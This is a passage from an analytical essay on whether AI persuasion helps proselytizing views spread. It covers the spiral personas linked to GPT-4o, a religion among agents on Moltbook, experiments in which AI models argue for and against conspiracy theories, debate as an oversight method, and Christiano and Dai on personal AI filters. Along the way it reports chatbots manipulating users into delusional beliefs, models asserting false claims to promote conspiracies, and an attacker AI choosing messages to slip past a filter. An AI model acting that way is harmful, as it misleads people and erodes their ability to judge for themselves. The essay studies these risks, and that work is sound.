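Private conversations can reveal some of what public posts leave out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes one user who showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence that it wasn't sentient. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked hard to suppress. This is good evidence that a chatbot can draw someone into such a belief, but it doesn't show whether the user then drew in anyone else.

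Lopez later estimated that there had been about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). She had cited around 190 million daily ChatGPT users in her original post, so that would be roughly one case for every 19,000 users. Nearly all the numbers come from Lopez. She also wrote the CivAI article that TechRepublic presents as documenting a similar pattern, so it isn't independent confirmation.

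### Did the users catch it from each other?

Ten thousand people could have come to the same belief because converts convinced others, or because the same chatbot convinced each of them separately. Growth compounds only in the first case.

Most of the evidence suggests that the behaviour comes from the chatbot rather than from other users. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months, and then a sudden burst at the start of April, which she suspects was caused by an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. Users were sometimes upset to find that strangers had published what they took to be their own private insights, which suggests that they hadn't got the ideas from those strangers. CivAI reports that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously. TechRepublic reports that Lopez produced something similar in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data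 ends in August 2024, before there was a wave of such posts to learn from.

Some users also copied seeds. In the few full transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed they had come across, and CivAI's article describes users publishing seeds they had found online. So some people probably received a seed, found that it worked and passed it on. That is close to a recruit recruiting others, though no one has published a chain of named or dated accounts in which it happened.

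Even if converts often recruited others, they may not have recruited enough to keep the numbers from shrinking. Suppose that the 30% of users who start a project all try to recruit, and the rest recruit nobody. Each project then has to bring in more than three new users on average just to keep the number of users steady. Many fell far short of that. Smartmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech account of an investigation by The Verge, says that plenty of the accounts got practically no response. In another account of the same investigation, Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a user urges readers to spread the message through books, videos, music and scientific papers, and complains that people don't want to believe it. A few very popular seeds could still have made up for many failures.

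Some users were trying to reach future AI models rather than people, and Lopez says that many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to end up in those models' training data. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, mocks this as possibly the loneliest missionary work ever attempted. But if it worked, one manifesto could affect the chatbots of millions of people who had never read it, and engagement on Reddit wouldn't measure that influence.

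### Douglas's predictions

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) asked what would follow if the comparison with parasites were taken seriously. He argued that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information, which can exist in models and in people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. So a persona could be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it spreads aggressively, much as a kind believer can spread a harmful doctrine.

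Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend on how it gets from host to host, and Douglas applied this to the routes a persona can take:

- A persona that lasts through a long private relationship needs its user to stay reasonably well, so selection should favour milder patterns.
- If the pattern spreads through a user's public posts, the user only has to be well enough to post. More harm is compatible with success, and a dramatic breakdown might even attract attention.
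- If it spreads by getting into training data, it no longer matters what happens to the user after they upload the text.
- When it passes directly between AIs, nothing selects against harm to humans at all.

The same reasoning applies to doctrines with human authors. Anna's doctrine spreads through friendships, so a version that made its members unbearable would soon run out of willing listeners. A doctrine that spreads by mass posting to strangers could still spread while wearing out its members much faster.

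Douglas made four predictions. Distinct strains should appear within a year or so, each suited to its own route and audience. Features that help the pattern spread, such as calls for AI rights, should persist, while decorative ones like spirals should drift. If AI companies suppress the personas, subtler versions should appear within months. Harm should become more uneven, with many quiet, harmless cases, some dramatic ones and fewer in between. He thought the first prediction was the easiest to prove wrong, and wrote that it would be evidence against strong selection pressure if the phenomenon still looked as uniform in late 2026.

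As of late 2026, the evidence is mostly against Douglas. Accounts published in August and September still describe the same spirals, talk of consciousness and demand for AI rights. None describes a rival strain built around something like getting rich quickly, which he had suggested as a possible niche. Știrile ProTV says that newer models have become more cautious about the spiral, but there are no reports that a disguised version has evolved to get round them.

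This is a weak test, though. Journalists looking back at 2025 will describe spiralism as it was then, and they might not count a strain that had dropped the spirals. Nobody appears to have published a systematic search for variants. Douglas also said there might be too few rounds of copying for strains to separate if the phenomenon stayed small, which it did.

The uniformity may also have a simpler explanation than strong or weak selection. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred messages that AI agents would pass on to one another, and found that themes of consciousness, persistence and resonance kept turning up, whatever the message was about. They suggest that models may associate these themes with the spread of ideas. If so, similar personas would keep appearing without descending from one another.

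### What happened when GPT-4o went away

One commenter on Douglas's post thought the matter was already settled, writing that new cases seemed to have stopped forming at scale when GPT-4o ended. The commenter concluded that the cause was a tendency of that model, not an idea that could move between models.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 but brought it back within days after users protested. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, while facing eight lawsuits alleging that the chatbot's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). TechRepublic reports that spiral posts then dropped sharply.

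That fits the commenter's view fairly well, but posts are not new cases, and people who already had a persona may have stopped posting. Even a fall in new cases wouldn't prove that users hadn't been spreading personas to each other, because if seeds worked best on GPT-4o, removing it would have stopped the copying too. The sudden start in April 2025 is better evidence that the model was the main source.

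Withdrawing a model doesn't necessarily remove the persona. Lopez found that users could move personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to rebuild the model themselves. But few users have the skill or patience for that. One company's decisions about one product seem to have affected the movement's size more than anything its members did, so the movement looks more like German radio than the printing press.

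Many of the people who got involved stayed involved for months. In March 2026, Lopez wrote that about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about the spiral since the previous August. In August 2026, TechRepublic also reported her saying that about half were still active. Either hardly anyone left in between, or the later figure repeats the earlier one. Both figures are far higher than the share of an opinion shift that lasted in the longest persuasion experiment. These users talked to their chatbots for months rather than fifteen minutes, which suggests that repeated conversation makes a difference, but only weakly, because Lopez was tracking people who were already committed enough to post.

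The protests of August 2025 are also the clearest example here of people using AI for activism. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that many of the private messages asking him to bring back GPT-4o were clearly written by GPT-4o. The campaign got the model back, at least for six months. But its members were lobbying a company, and the messages aren't evidence that the campaign won over anyone who wasn't already attached to the model.

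### Churches and chatbots

Established religions would be a better test of Anna's case, because their members already have a doctrine and many already want to spread it. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, has covered Bible chatbots and self-proclaimed prophets who say a chatbot caused their spiritual awakening. People have had millions of conversations with a character called Jesus Christ on Character.AI, a site for talking to invented personalities.

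Those numbers measure use, not conversion. Someone who asks a Bible app a question usually does so by choice, and may well have been a Christian for decades. As the growth model showed, such a chatbot could still help a church grow by keeping members who would otherwise leave. But that is quite different from using a chatbot to find strangers.

There seem to be no published figures on how many people have joined a religion because of a chatbot, but they wouldn't be very hard to collect. The Latter-day Saints count every baptism, so they could ask each new convert how they first contacted the church and how much of the conversation was with an AI. A year later, they could ask whether the convert had used AI to invite anyone else, which matters most here.

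New religions have had less trouble attracting people who credit an AI with the doctrine. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) relays a report from January 2025, before the spiral boom, of an AI-generated religion with human devotees and its own cryptocurrency token. Anyone who holds the token profits if newcomers buy it and push up the price, which gives holders a reason to recruit whether or not they believe the doctrine, so it would be hard to tell how much of any growth came from belief.

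### The religion on Moltbook

In early 2026, AI agents (systems that can plan and use tools as well as write text) appeared to found a religion with no human members. Moltbook, the Reddit-like site where this happened, opened on 28 January as a place where only agents could post and humans could watch. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* reports that an agent called RenBot took the title "The Shellbreaker" and announced the new faith. Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform* says that founding it was one of the first things the agents did.

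The site had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days, but most of these supposed followers had hardly written anything. Together, the accounts had produced about 62,000 posts, or one for every 24 accounts, and 2.3 million comments, or about one and a half per account.

Humans also had more to do with Crustafarianism than the rule against human posts suggests. According to Michigan Public (2026), people make the agents, can give them a personality and upload them to the site. An owner who thought a lobster religion would be funny could tell an agent to preach it, and the post would look the same as one the agent came up with by itself. The posts alone therefore can't show how much of the religion came from humans, and the safest description is that people and agents produced it together.

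Even if the agents had written all of it, it would be weak evidence about human values, because an agent that declares itself a Crustafarian may have no trace of this in its next session unless something saves it to memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues got ideas to spread this way, through messages between agents and notes that the agents kept for later. Agents with no task were more susceptible, which may apply to Moltbook, since its founder had described it as somewhere for bots to spend their spare time. But harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The researchers also planted each idea, and there were no humans to convert.

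An agent's conversion would matter to the argument if the agent then converted its owner, or persuaded other people's agents to try to convert their owners. The spiral personas suggest that a chatbot can convert its user, but there is no documented case of this starting on Moltbook.

### Where the record stops

| Case | A person takes up a view that calls for spreading it | They use AI to recruit | Someone else joins as a result | The new member recruits with AI |
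|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral personas | Well documented | Well documented, though how many did so is unknown | Probable in some cases, through seeds | Plausible, but no traced chain |
| Campaign for GPT-4o | Attachment to a model more than a doctrine | AI-written lobbying of OpenAI | Not documented | Not documented |
| Religious chatbots | Long before AI | Chatbots exist, but many serve existing believers | No conversion figures | Not documented |
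| Moltbook | Agents, set up by humans | Agents addressing other agents | No documented human converts | No documented human converts |

A researcher could probably fill in the blank at the end of the first row from public data. People who copy a seed's text tend to copy its oddities too, so the researcher could take a seed with an unusual phrase, find every dated post that contains the phrase, and see whether people who replied to the seed later published it themselves. If most seeds had only one or two generations of copies, the users were mostly a product of GPT-4o. Long chains would mean that the third premise already held on a small scale.

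A search like this would not find Anna. Her assistant's messages to Ben look like letters from a friend, and if Ben's assistant later writes to somebody else, the only records are in private inboxes and on the servers of the companies that run the assistants. The spiral personas were noticed because their users posted long public messages in an unmistakable style. A doctrine spreading quietly among friends could have reached far more than 10,000 people before anyone outside noticed, so the lack of a documented case is only modest evidence that there isn't one.

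## Does cheaper persuasion favour truer views?

In the growth model, Anna and Carla were equally persuasive and differed only in how much effort they made. But one of their views may be better supported, and AI also makes good reasons easier to find. Ben now hears the case against a doctrine only if somebody he knows is able and willing to make it. He could instead ask a capable assistant for the strongest objections to anything Anna sends him and have them within a minute. If people usually find the better case more convincing once they have heard both, AI persuasion could help true views spread more than it helps views with zealous supporters.

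### Christiano's reply to Kokotajlo

Christiano's comments on *Persuasion Tools* give some reason to expect a mild outcome. He called values "attractive" if they tend to win people over in a given technological and social situation. A new technology may change which values are attractive, but he expected the newly attractive values to resemble the old ones, so many people would already hold them. He didn't think anyone could use persuasion tools to fill the world with people who want to make paperclips, because more normal human values would easily be more attractive. The usual hope, as he described it, is that thinking and talking make smarter versions of our present values more attractive than random bad ones. He took Kokotajlo to be asking why this would still hold after a large change in circumstances.

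He also doubted that persuasion was special, since any change in how people deliberate can change which values win. If better arguing were the danger, perhaps people should worry much more about education. In his view, the key factor was some ratio of people's skill at persuasion to their other skills that shape the future. He was unsure whether AI would improve or worsen that ratio, but he thought any sharp change called for unusual caution.

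Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips but not about the speed. He thought that ideas adapt much faster than genes but still need time, and that technology might change conditions again before the best-adapted ideas had appeared and spread. He thought this might already have happened. He also saw no clear reason why attractive values should be good ones, even without new technology. On education, he guessed that the internet had affected public reasoning more than twenty years of changes in American schools had. He singled out AI persuasion because he expected it to arrive soon and make ideologies stronger and harder to leave.

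Christiano is probably right that the winning views would be familiar ones, but some of the world's most common views already tell people to spread them. If one of these grew from a tenth of the population to nine tenths, most people would lose the values they had, even though nobody would have adopted a value that was new to the world.

His point about relative skill is harder to answer. If AI helps people judge arguments as much as it helps them make arguments, bad arguments won't necessarily become more successful.

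### Competition as a check on bad thinking

Christiano wants to decouple moral reflection from contests for influence, but he says he finds the idea scary as well as exciting, because competition pushes people to reason well. He gives the examples of a person who doesn't care what happens with her resources and never wants to think about it seriously, and a community that reasons so badly that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do. He also imagines someone so careless that, given long enough, he will build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. Normally these people would lose influence to others who cared more or thought better, but complete decoupling would let them keep it however badly they reasoned.

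He didn't consider competition a robust safeguard, and he had no settled view on how much of it to keep. He mentioned possibly allowing safer kinds, such as countries competing to be good places to live. He also thought careful people could get some of the benefit of competition on their own, by noticing where their choices would make them lose and asking whether they still endorsed those choices.

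How well competition corrects false beliefs depends on what people compete at. A community with false beliefs about soil will have worse harvests than its neighbours. But a community that competes for converts loses only when it fails to convince people. Carla, who holds back on principle, loses influence to Anna just as the careless man would. AI could also weaken the correction that harvests provide. If a good assistant runs the community's farms, its members can hold false beliefs about soil without going hungry.

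### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that truth benefits from cheap persuasion comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that evidence would rarely change believers' minds, because the theories met needs such as a desire for certainty. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 believers. Each described a theory and the evidence for it, and then GPT-4 Turbo either argued against that evidence for about eight minutes or discussed something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated conversation in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. A follow-up two months after the first experiment found no sign that the effect had faded. By contrast, only about 40% of the AI's effect on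 British political opinions remained after a month.

Those are the original figures, and the journal *Science* has since warned readers about problems with the study. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In September 2026 they released corrected data, which had 2,044 people in the main analyses and still showed a reduction in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

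To find out why the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later changed one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 people, reported in *Just the Facts*. Belief fell by 10.9 points with the usual instructions, by 11.6 when the AI was told to inform people without trying to persuade them, and by 9.1 when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. But it fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. In a second experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a whole conversation. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which facts also lowered belief when participants thought a person was providing them.

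This is encouraging for truer views, because it suggests that people respond to evidence even on subjects they care about. Among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview, belief still fell by 8 points in the versions that used evidence. But most people kept believing their theory. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, only about one in six people who began on the "true" side of the scale crossed to the "false" side after the usual conversation.

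The AI also does less well when it has few facts to use. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested it within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. It lowered belief in new conspiracy theories by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people not to jump to conclusions. Disputes about God or about what people owe strangers may also give the AI fewer facts to use than disputes about the moon landing do.

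### Talking people into them

Those experiments only had the AI argue against conspiracy theories, so they can't show whether it would promote them equally well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both directions with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

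| AI model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | Share of claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
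| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage when the AI was free to lie. In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger, though a pooled analysis in the same paper suggests the opposite. As in the contest with debaters, people seem to have had trouble telling which claims were false.

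True views did better in some other respects. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false beliefs were also easy to undo. After a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. However, participants knew by then that the first AI had misled them, and nobody would tell Ben that.

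Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly changed how well it debunked them. Some of the drop occurred because the AI began arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. But when it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, which fits Rand's point that accurate claims can mislead by omission.

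GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So a company can give true claims a large advantage. It is much harder to see how a company could do this for moral and religious doctrines, because it would first have to decide which are true.

### How large an advantage would truth need?

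Even if an AI convinces people equally well of true and false claims, they may be less willing to repeat the false ones. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After participants heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. Hearing the case for the theory had much less effect. With Claude and Grok, which had raised belief by more than 20 points, the proportion who would publish a supporting post rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. When the AI followed its instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect as promotion on what people would post.

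The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing false claims can damage their reputation. If so, false views could spread slowly even if many people privately believe them. But nobody published these posts, and the theories didn't tell believers to spread them. Anna's doctrine does tell believers to spread it, and her assistant writes privately to one friend, so fear of looking foolish in public may not hold Anna back much.

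These results give a rough idea of whether a true view could win more converts than a false one whose holders try harder to spread it. Suppose Carla's view is the true one, and each conversation for it is 2.4 times as effective as one for Anna's, which is the ratio the instruction to be accurate produced (11.0 points against 4.6). Anna makes 50 times as much effort as Carla, so she still wins about 21 times as many converts. If Carla's converts were also three times as willing to share their view, Anna would still win about seven times as many.

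Truer views do better when people have no attention to spare. In the earlier example with five messages to one, the proselytizing view took 18 years to grow from 1% of the population to half. If each message for the modest view counted 2.4 times as much, this would take 49 years. Adding the threefold advantage in sharing would make the proselytizing view shrink instead. So an advantage of the size the experiments found might be enough to overcome a moderately zealous doctrine, but not one whose members make 50 times the effort.

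Retention may matter more than either of these advantages. In the growth model's starting case, with 30% of people out of reach, a doctrine could not grow if its members left twice as fast. False views might well lose people faster, because their holders keep running into evidence against them. The experiments don't show whether they do, because the researchers rightly corrected the false beliefs straight after the conversation instead of waiting to see how long they lasted.

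### Hearing both sides

True views should benefit most when people hear the arguments both for and against a view. In an experiment described by WashU (2026), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, 4,293 American voters read an article promoting a false rumour about elections. Beforehand, some read a short AI-written article explaining what was wrong with the rumour, while others read about remote work. Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among those who had read about remote work and fell slightly among those who had read the explanation, a difference of 0.55 points. A week later the effect was smaller but still present.

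AI safety researchers have studied a more demanding version of this. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. They hoped lying in such a debate would be harder than refuting a lie. If they were right, more skilful debaters should lead judges to the truth more often.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a strong AI model argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The judge couldn't read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive,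 the judges became more accurate.

This is probably the strongest experimental support for the idea that cheap persuasion favours truth. It applies to contests in which both sides argue with equal skill and the judge can check some of the evidence. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) and found more mixed results. Debate clearly helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, it wasn't reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

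Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a single AI adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Debate did better on every kind of task. Ben is closer to the judge with a single adviser, because Carla hasn't told her assistant to answer Anna's. Zeal therefore affects whether a debate happens, and without one, Ben benefits little from any advantage truth has in debates.

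### Moral arguments over 44 years

Moral questions, unlike questions about stories and elections, may not have right answers. The best evidence on whether arguments change moral opinions in a consistent direction comes from *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019), by Strimling (who also co-wrote the work on repeated learning), Irina Vartanova and two colleagues. They compared 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues with the kinds of argument that people connect with each position.

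Their model builds on an earlier finding in psychology that liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm and fairness, while mainly conservatives accept arguments about loyalty, authority or purity. People occasionally reconsider an opinion after hearing an argument they accept. A position with more harm and fairness arguments on its side can therefore persuade both groups, whereas a position that relies on purity mostly persuades conservatives. The model predicts that opinion in both groups will move towards the side with the advantage in harm and fairness arguments, and faster if the advantage is larger. The polls fitted these predictions closely. The best-known example is gay rights, on which opinion changed unusually fast.

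So the arguments available for a position can predict where moral opinion goes, and by this account the side with more zealous supporters need not win. However, the study did not measure how hard each side campaigned, so it doesn't show whether arguments or campaigning matter more. It also can't show that opinion moved towards moral truth, because the polls would look the same whether morality is really about harm and fairness or these are just the considerations that were already the most widely accepted.

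AI could also change the advantage itself. Supporters of some positions used to have trouble finding a good argument about harm, but an AI assistant can produce one for almost any position. A proselytizing view, such as Hofstadter's two-claim system with its threat of hell, may already have the strongest harm argument there is.

### What "truer" could mean for values

In his exchange with Christiano, Kokotajlo noted that beliefs can get feedback from reality more easily than values can, although plenty of false beliefs seem attractive too. If Anna's doctrine says the world will end in March, Ben can check in April. He has no similar way to check a claim that everyone ought to spread the doctrine. He can object that the duty seems cruel or absurd, but Anna may disagree about what is cruel, and they may have no test that both accept.

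The difference isn't absolute, because many moral views depend partly on factual claims. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports a study of 1,224 people in which factual conversations with an AI lowered belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and improved the attitudes of people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews. Correcting factual errors can therefore weaken a bad moral view that rests on them. But cheap fact-checking might also favour doctrines that make no checkable claims, because they would escape correction along with the accurate ones.

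Suppose first that there are moral truths that don't depend on what people think. Cheap persuasion would then favour true views if good moral arguments convince people more often than bad ones, by enough to outweigh any extra effort that goes into spreading false views. The history of moral opinion may give some hope of this, but we can use it as evidence only if we already know which changes were improvements. The true view might also tell people to spread it, in which case selection for zeal would help. But selection would favour a false view just as much if its holders made the same effort, so the success of a zealous view would tell us very little about whether it was true.

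If there are no moral truths of this kind, calling one view truer than another has to mean something like "closer to what people would endorse on reflection". By that standard, Ben still goes wrong if he adopts Anna's doctrine because her assistant never mentioned what happens to people who leave it, and he would reject the doctrine if he knew. The argument about AI persuasion therefore doesn't need moral truths, as long as people would endorse some values and not others on reflection.

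But what Ben would endorse may depend on how his reflection goes. Someone who hears Anna's case first and the objections a year later might settle on a different view from someone who hears them in the opposite order, and both might sincerely approve of their conclusions. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving people the same moral arguments in different orders, with plenty of time and no pressure, and checking whether they end up agreeing. If they mostly did, "truer" would have a fairly clear meaning, and we could ask whether AI persuasion moves people towards truer views. If they didn't, Anna, Ben and Carla might each have several sets of values they could endorse, and an assistant that reached them early could affect which ones they chose without telling them anything false.

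## Can people's own AI filters stop unwanted conversion?

Ben's assistant could read Anna's messages before he does. If it worked out that another AI had written them to convert him, it could warn him, answer the arguments or hold the messages back. In 2021, Dai and Christiano argued about whether such filters could work, in the exchange where Dai described an AI spreading X in a user's name. Christiano had posted a story about AI development going wrong, in which people's AIs still protected them from hostile persuasion. Dai asked how anyone could avoid such persuasion without retreating into an "info bubble" of trusted people and AIs.

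### Christiano's defences

Christiano expected people mostly to ignore strangers, because anyone who published an email address would receive far more messages than they could read. He compared this to physical safety. People today seldom deal with machines that nobody is responsible for, and he thought they would also want someone to be responsible for the messages they receive.

Automated systems would screen anything he did consider reading and show him what effect the sender intended. Senders would also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for anything he would, on reflection, judge harmful. Even if his defences caught attacks late, or caught only a few of them, attacking him would still cost something.

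Deposits could work well against mass mailings. If a sender has to deposit a dollar for each conversation and loses it one time in ten, the average cost of a conversation rises from 5 cents for computing to 15 cents. But Ben is unlikely to ask a friend for a deposit. Liability also requires someone to complain, and if Anna's assistant converts Ben, he will be grateful to her. Only his own assistant, or a court willing to overrule him, could then say that she had harmed him.

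Christiano also argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. An attacker who generates many messages and picks the most effective has to predict how each would affect the reader. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction, and can object if the message would work for a reason the reader wouldn't endorse. He admitted that defenders have to guard against every kind of attack while an attacker needs only one that works, but he thought deposits and similar measures gave defenders some advantages too. He compared the problem to computer security and said it didn't seem especially hard in principle, but might be "too hard for civilization to cope with".

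He expected some people to be less careful than others. He thought the most easily manipulated people would in effect stop influencing the future for a while, and that many might regain influence later with help from states that still cared about them. That seems wrong for Anna's converts, who gain influence by recruiting others.

### A conversation that looks ordinary

Dai asked what a filter would say about the attack in his example, and he tried to design one himself. In his design, Christiano's AI could model what the real Dai might say and treat anything unlikely as a sign that someone had compromised him. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effect on the reader, without guessing whether the sender was malicious. If a message would lead him to a false belief, his AI could explain the error. If it contained a threat, his AI could help him apply his policy on threats.

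Dai replied that his attack would pass for a normal conversation. It might well include a false philosophical claim that neither Christiano nor his AI could recognise as false. To catch it, they would need to know which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true answers in philosophy. Dai calls this the problem of metaphilosophy, and nobody has solved it.

This is a serious problem for the claim about equal skill. Anna's assistant only has to predict whether a message will move Ben. Ben's assistant can predict that too, but it also has to judge whether the message should move him, because good arguments move people as well. Dai noted in 2018 that success at persuading is the easier of the two to measure. According to a comment on *Risks from AI persuasion*, the gap may be widest in philosophy, where people have little idea what makes an explanation correct.

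In a separate discussion with Dai, another researcher suggested that the AI could warn its user without finding the error. It could say that a different letter would have convinced them of the opposite, and ask whether they still wanted to read this one. Dai answered that this would probably be true of every letter, since bad counterarguments persuade people too. The AI could supply counterarguments itself, but he thought people might then be afraid to send their friends any arguments, in case the friends' AIs talked the friends into the opposite view.

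Christiano eventually said he had misunderstood the attack. He had pictured it reaching people as they went about their ordinary business, while Dai meant people trying to work out together what is right. In that case, Christiano would tell his AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He also hoped to put off most shared moral deliberation until after very rapid technological change had ended. He worried that people wouldn't wait, and would keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them. Anna would be among the least likely to wait, because her doctrine is to convert people now.

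### What Ben's opinion is evidence of

Christiano's most precise argument is about what a person's AI does after an attack. Let X be the judgment the person would reach about some question after ideal deliberation. Nobody can observe X, so the AI uses X′, the judgment the person reaches after thinking and talking in the real world, as evidence. It then acts on X″, its best guess about X. An attacker sends a message M to distort X′, hoping that this will also distort X″.

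Christiano concluded that if the AI knows what the attacker knows, M can't push X″ in any direction the attacker could predict. He also concluded that if M shifts X′ predictably, the AI knows that X′ has become a poorer guide to X.

The first conclusion follows from a basic rule of probability. Before anyone sees a piece of evidence, the average of the estimates they might hold afterwards has to equal the estimate they hold now. If we write I for everything the attacker knows, and the AI knows all of it too, then

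E[X″ | I] = E[X | I]

The right-hand side is the attacker's own expectation of X. Sending M doesn't change it, because X is what the person would conclude under ideal conditions, whatever messages they actually receive.

Suppose Ben's assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that he would endorse Anna's doctrine after ideal deliberation. Anna's campaign raises the chance that he accepts the doctrine from 80% to 95% if he would endorse it after ideal deliberation, and from 20% to 80% if he wouldn't.

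| Illustrative case | Chance that Ben accepts the doctrine | Assistant's estimate if he accepts | Assistant's estimate if he rejects | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 32% | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| Campaign that the assistant knows about | 83% | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| Campaign that the assistant doesn't know about | 83% | 50% | 6% | 42.5% |

If the assistant knows about the campaign, its average estimate stays at 20%, as Christiano said. Anna can still do damage by making Ben's opinion nearly useless as evidence. His acceptance would have raised the estimate from 20% to 50% without the campaign, but now raises it only to 23%.

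The argument also covers only what Ben's assistant does, so his own beliefs remain unprotected. In the second row he still accepts the doctrine 83% of the time, and he may then ask his assistant to convert his friends. An intent-aligned assistant would help, since this is what Ben now wants. To act on X″ instead, it would have to tell him that he probably wouldn't endorse his new faith on reflection, and perhaps refuse to help. Christiano listed this as a complication of the simple case, since his AI would defer to him in a way quite different from treating his judgment as evidence. To stop the doctrine spreading without overruling Ben, the assistant has to act before he reads the messages.

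### When the attacker knows more

Christiano named two other complications. The first is that nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that X depends on. The second is that other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't. He thought the second was probably what worried Dai.

He imagined an attacker who drafts a few messages a person might plausibly send next, then sends the one that most advances the doctrine. An honest friend could have sent any one of these messages, but the errors they cause add up. In their British experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues similarly had a model choose each reply from at least twelve candidates.

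A good filter should notice this fairly quickly. Suppose an honest message moves Ben's opinion of the doctrine by zero points on average, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of twelve such messages would move him about 1.6 points towards it. Four messages selected this way would move him about 6.5 points, whereas four honest messages would move him more than 4 points in either direction only about one time in twenty. Christiano likewise expected the defender to become suspicious after a few messages.

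But the filter can draw this conclusion only if honest messages are known to average zero. If Anna's life has improved since she joined, her honest messages would favour the doctrine too. Ben's assistant receives only the message that was sent, not the eleven that Anna's assistant rejected, so it may be unable to tell careful selection from a good case. Christiano thought this could happen only if the right answer depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't, or if alignment requires the AI to defer to a process that involves other people.

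That exception probably covers much of what Ben would want to know. He has to ask other people what it is like to live by the doctrine, whether its members are happy and how they treat those who leave. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports a similar limit in AI judges, which were generally good at spotting manipulation on objective questions, but only when they could see the source material.

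### Warnings and watchdogs

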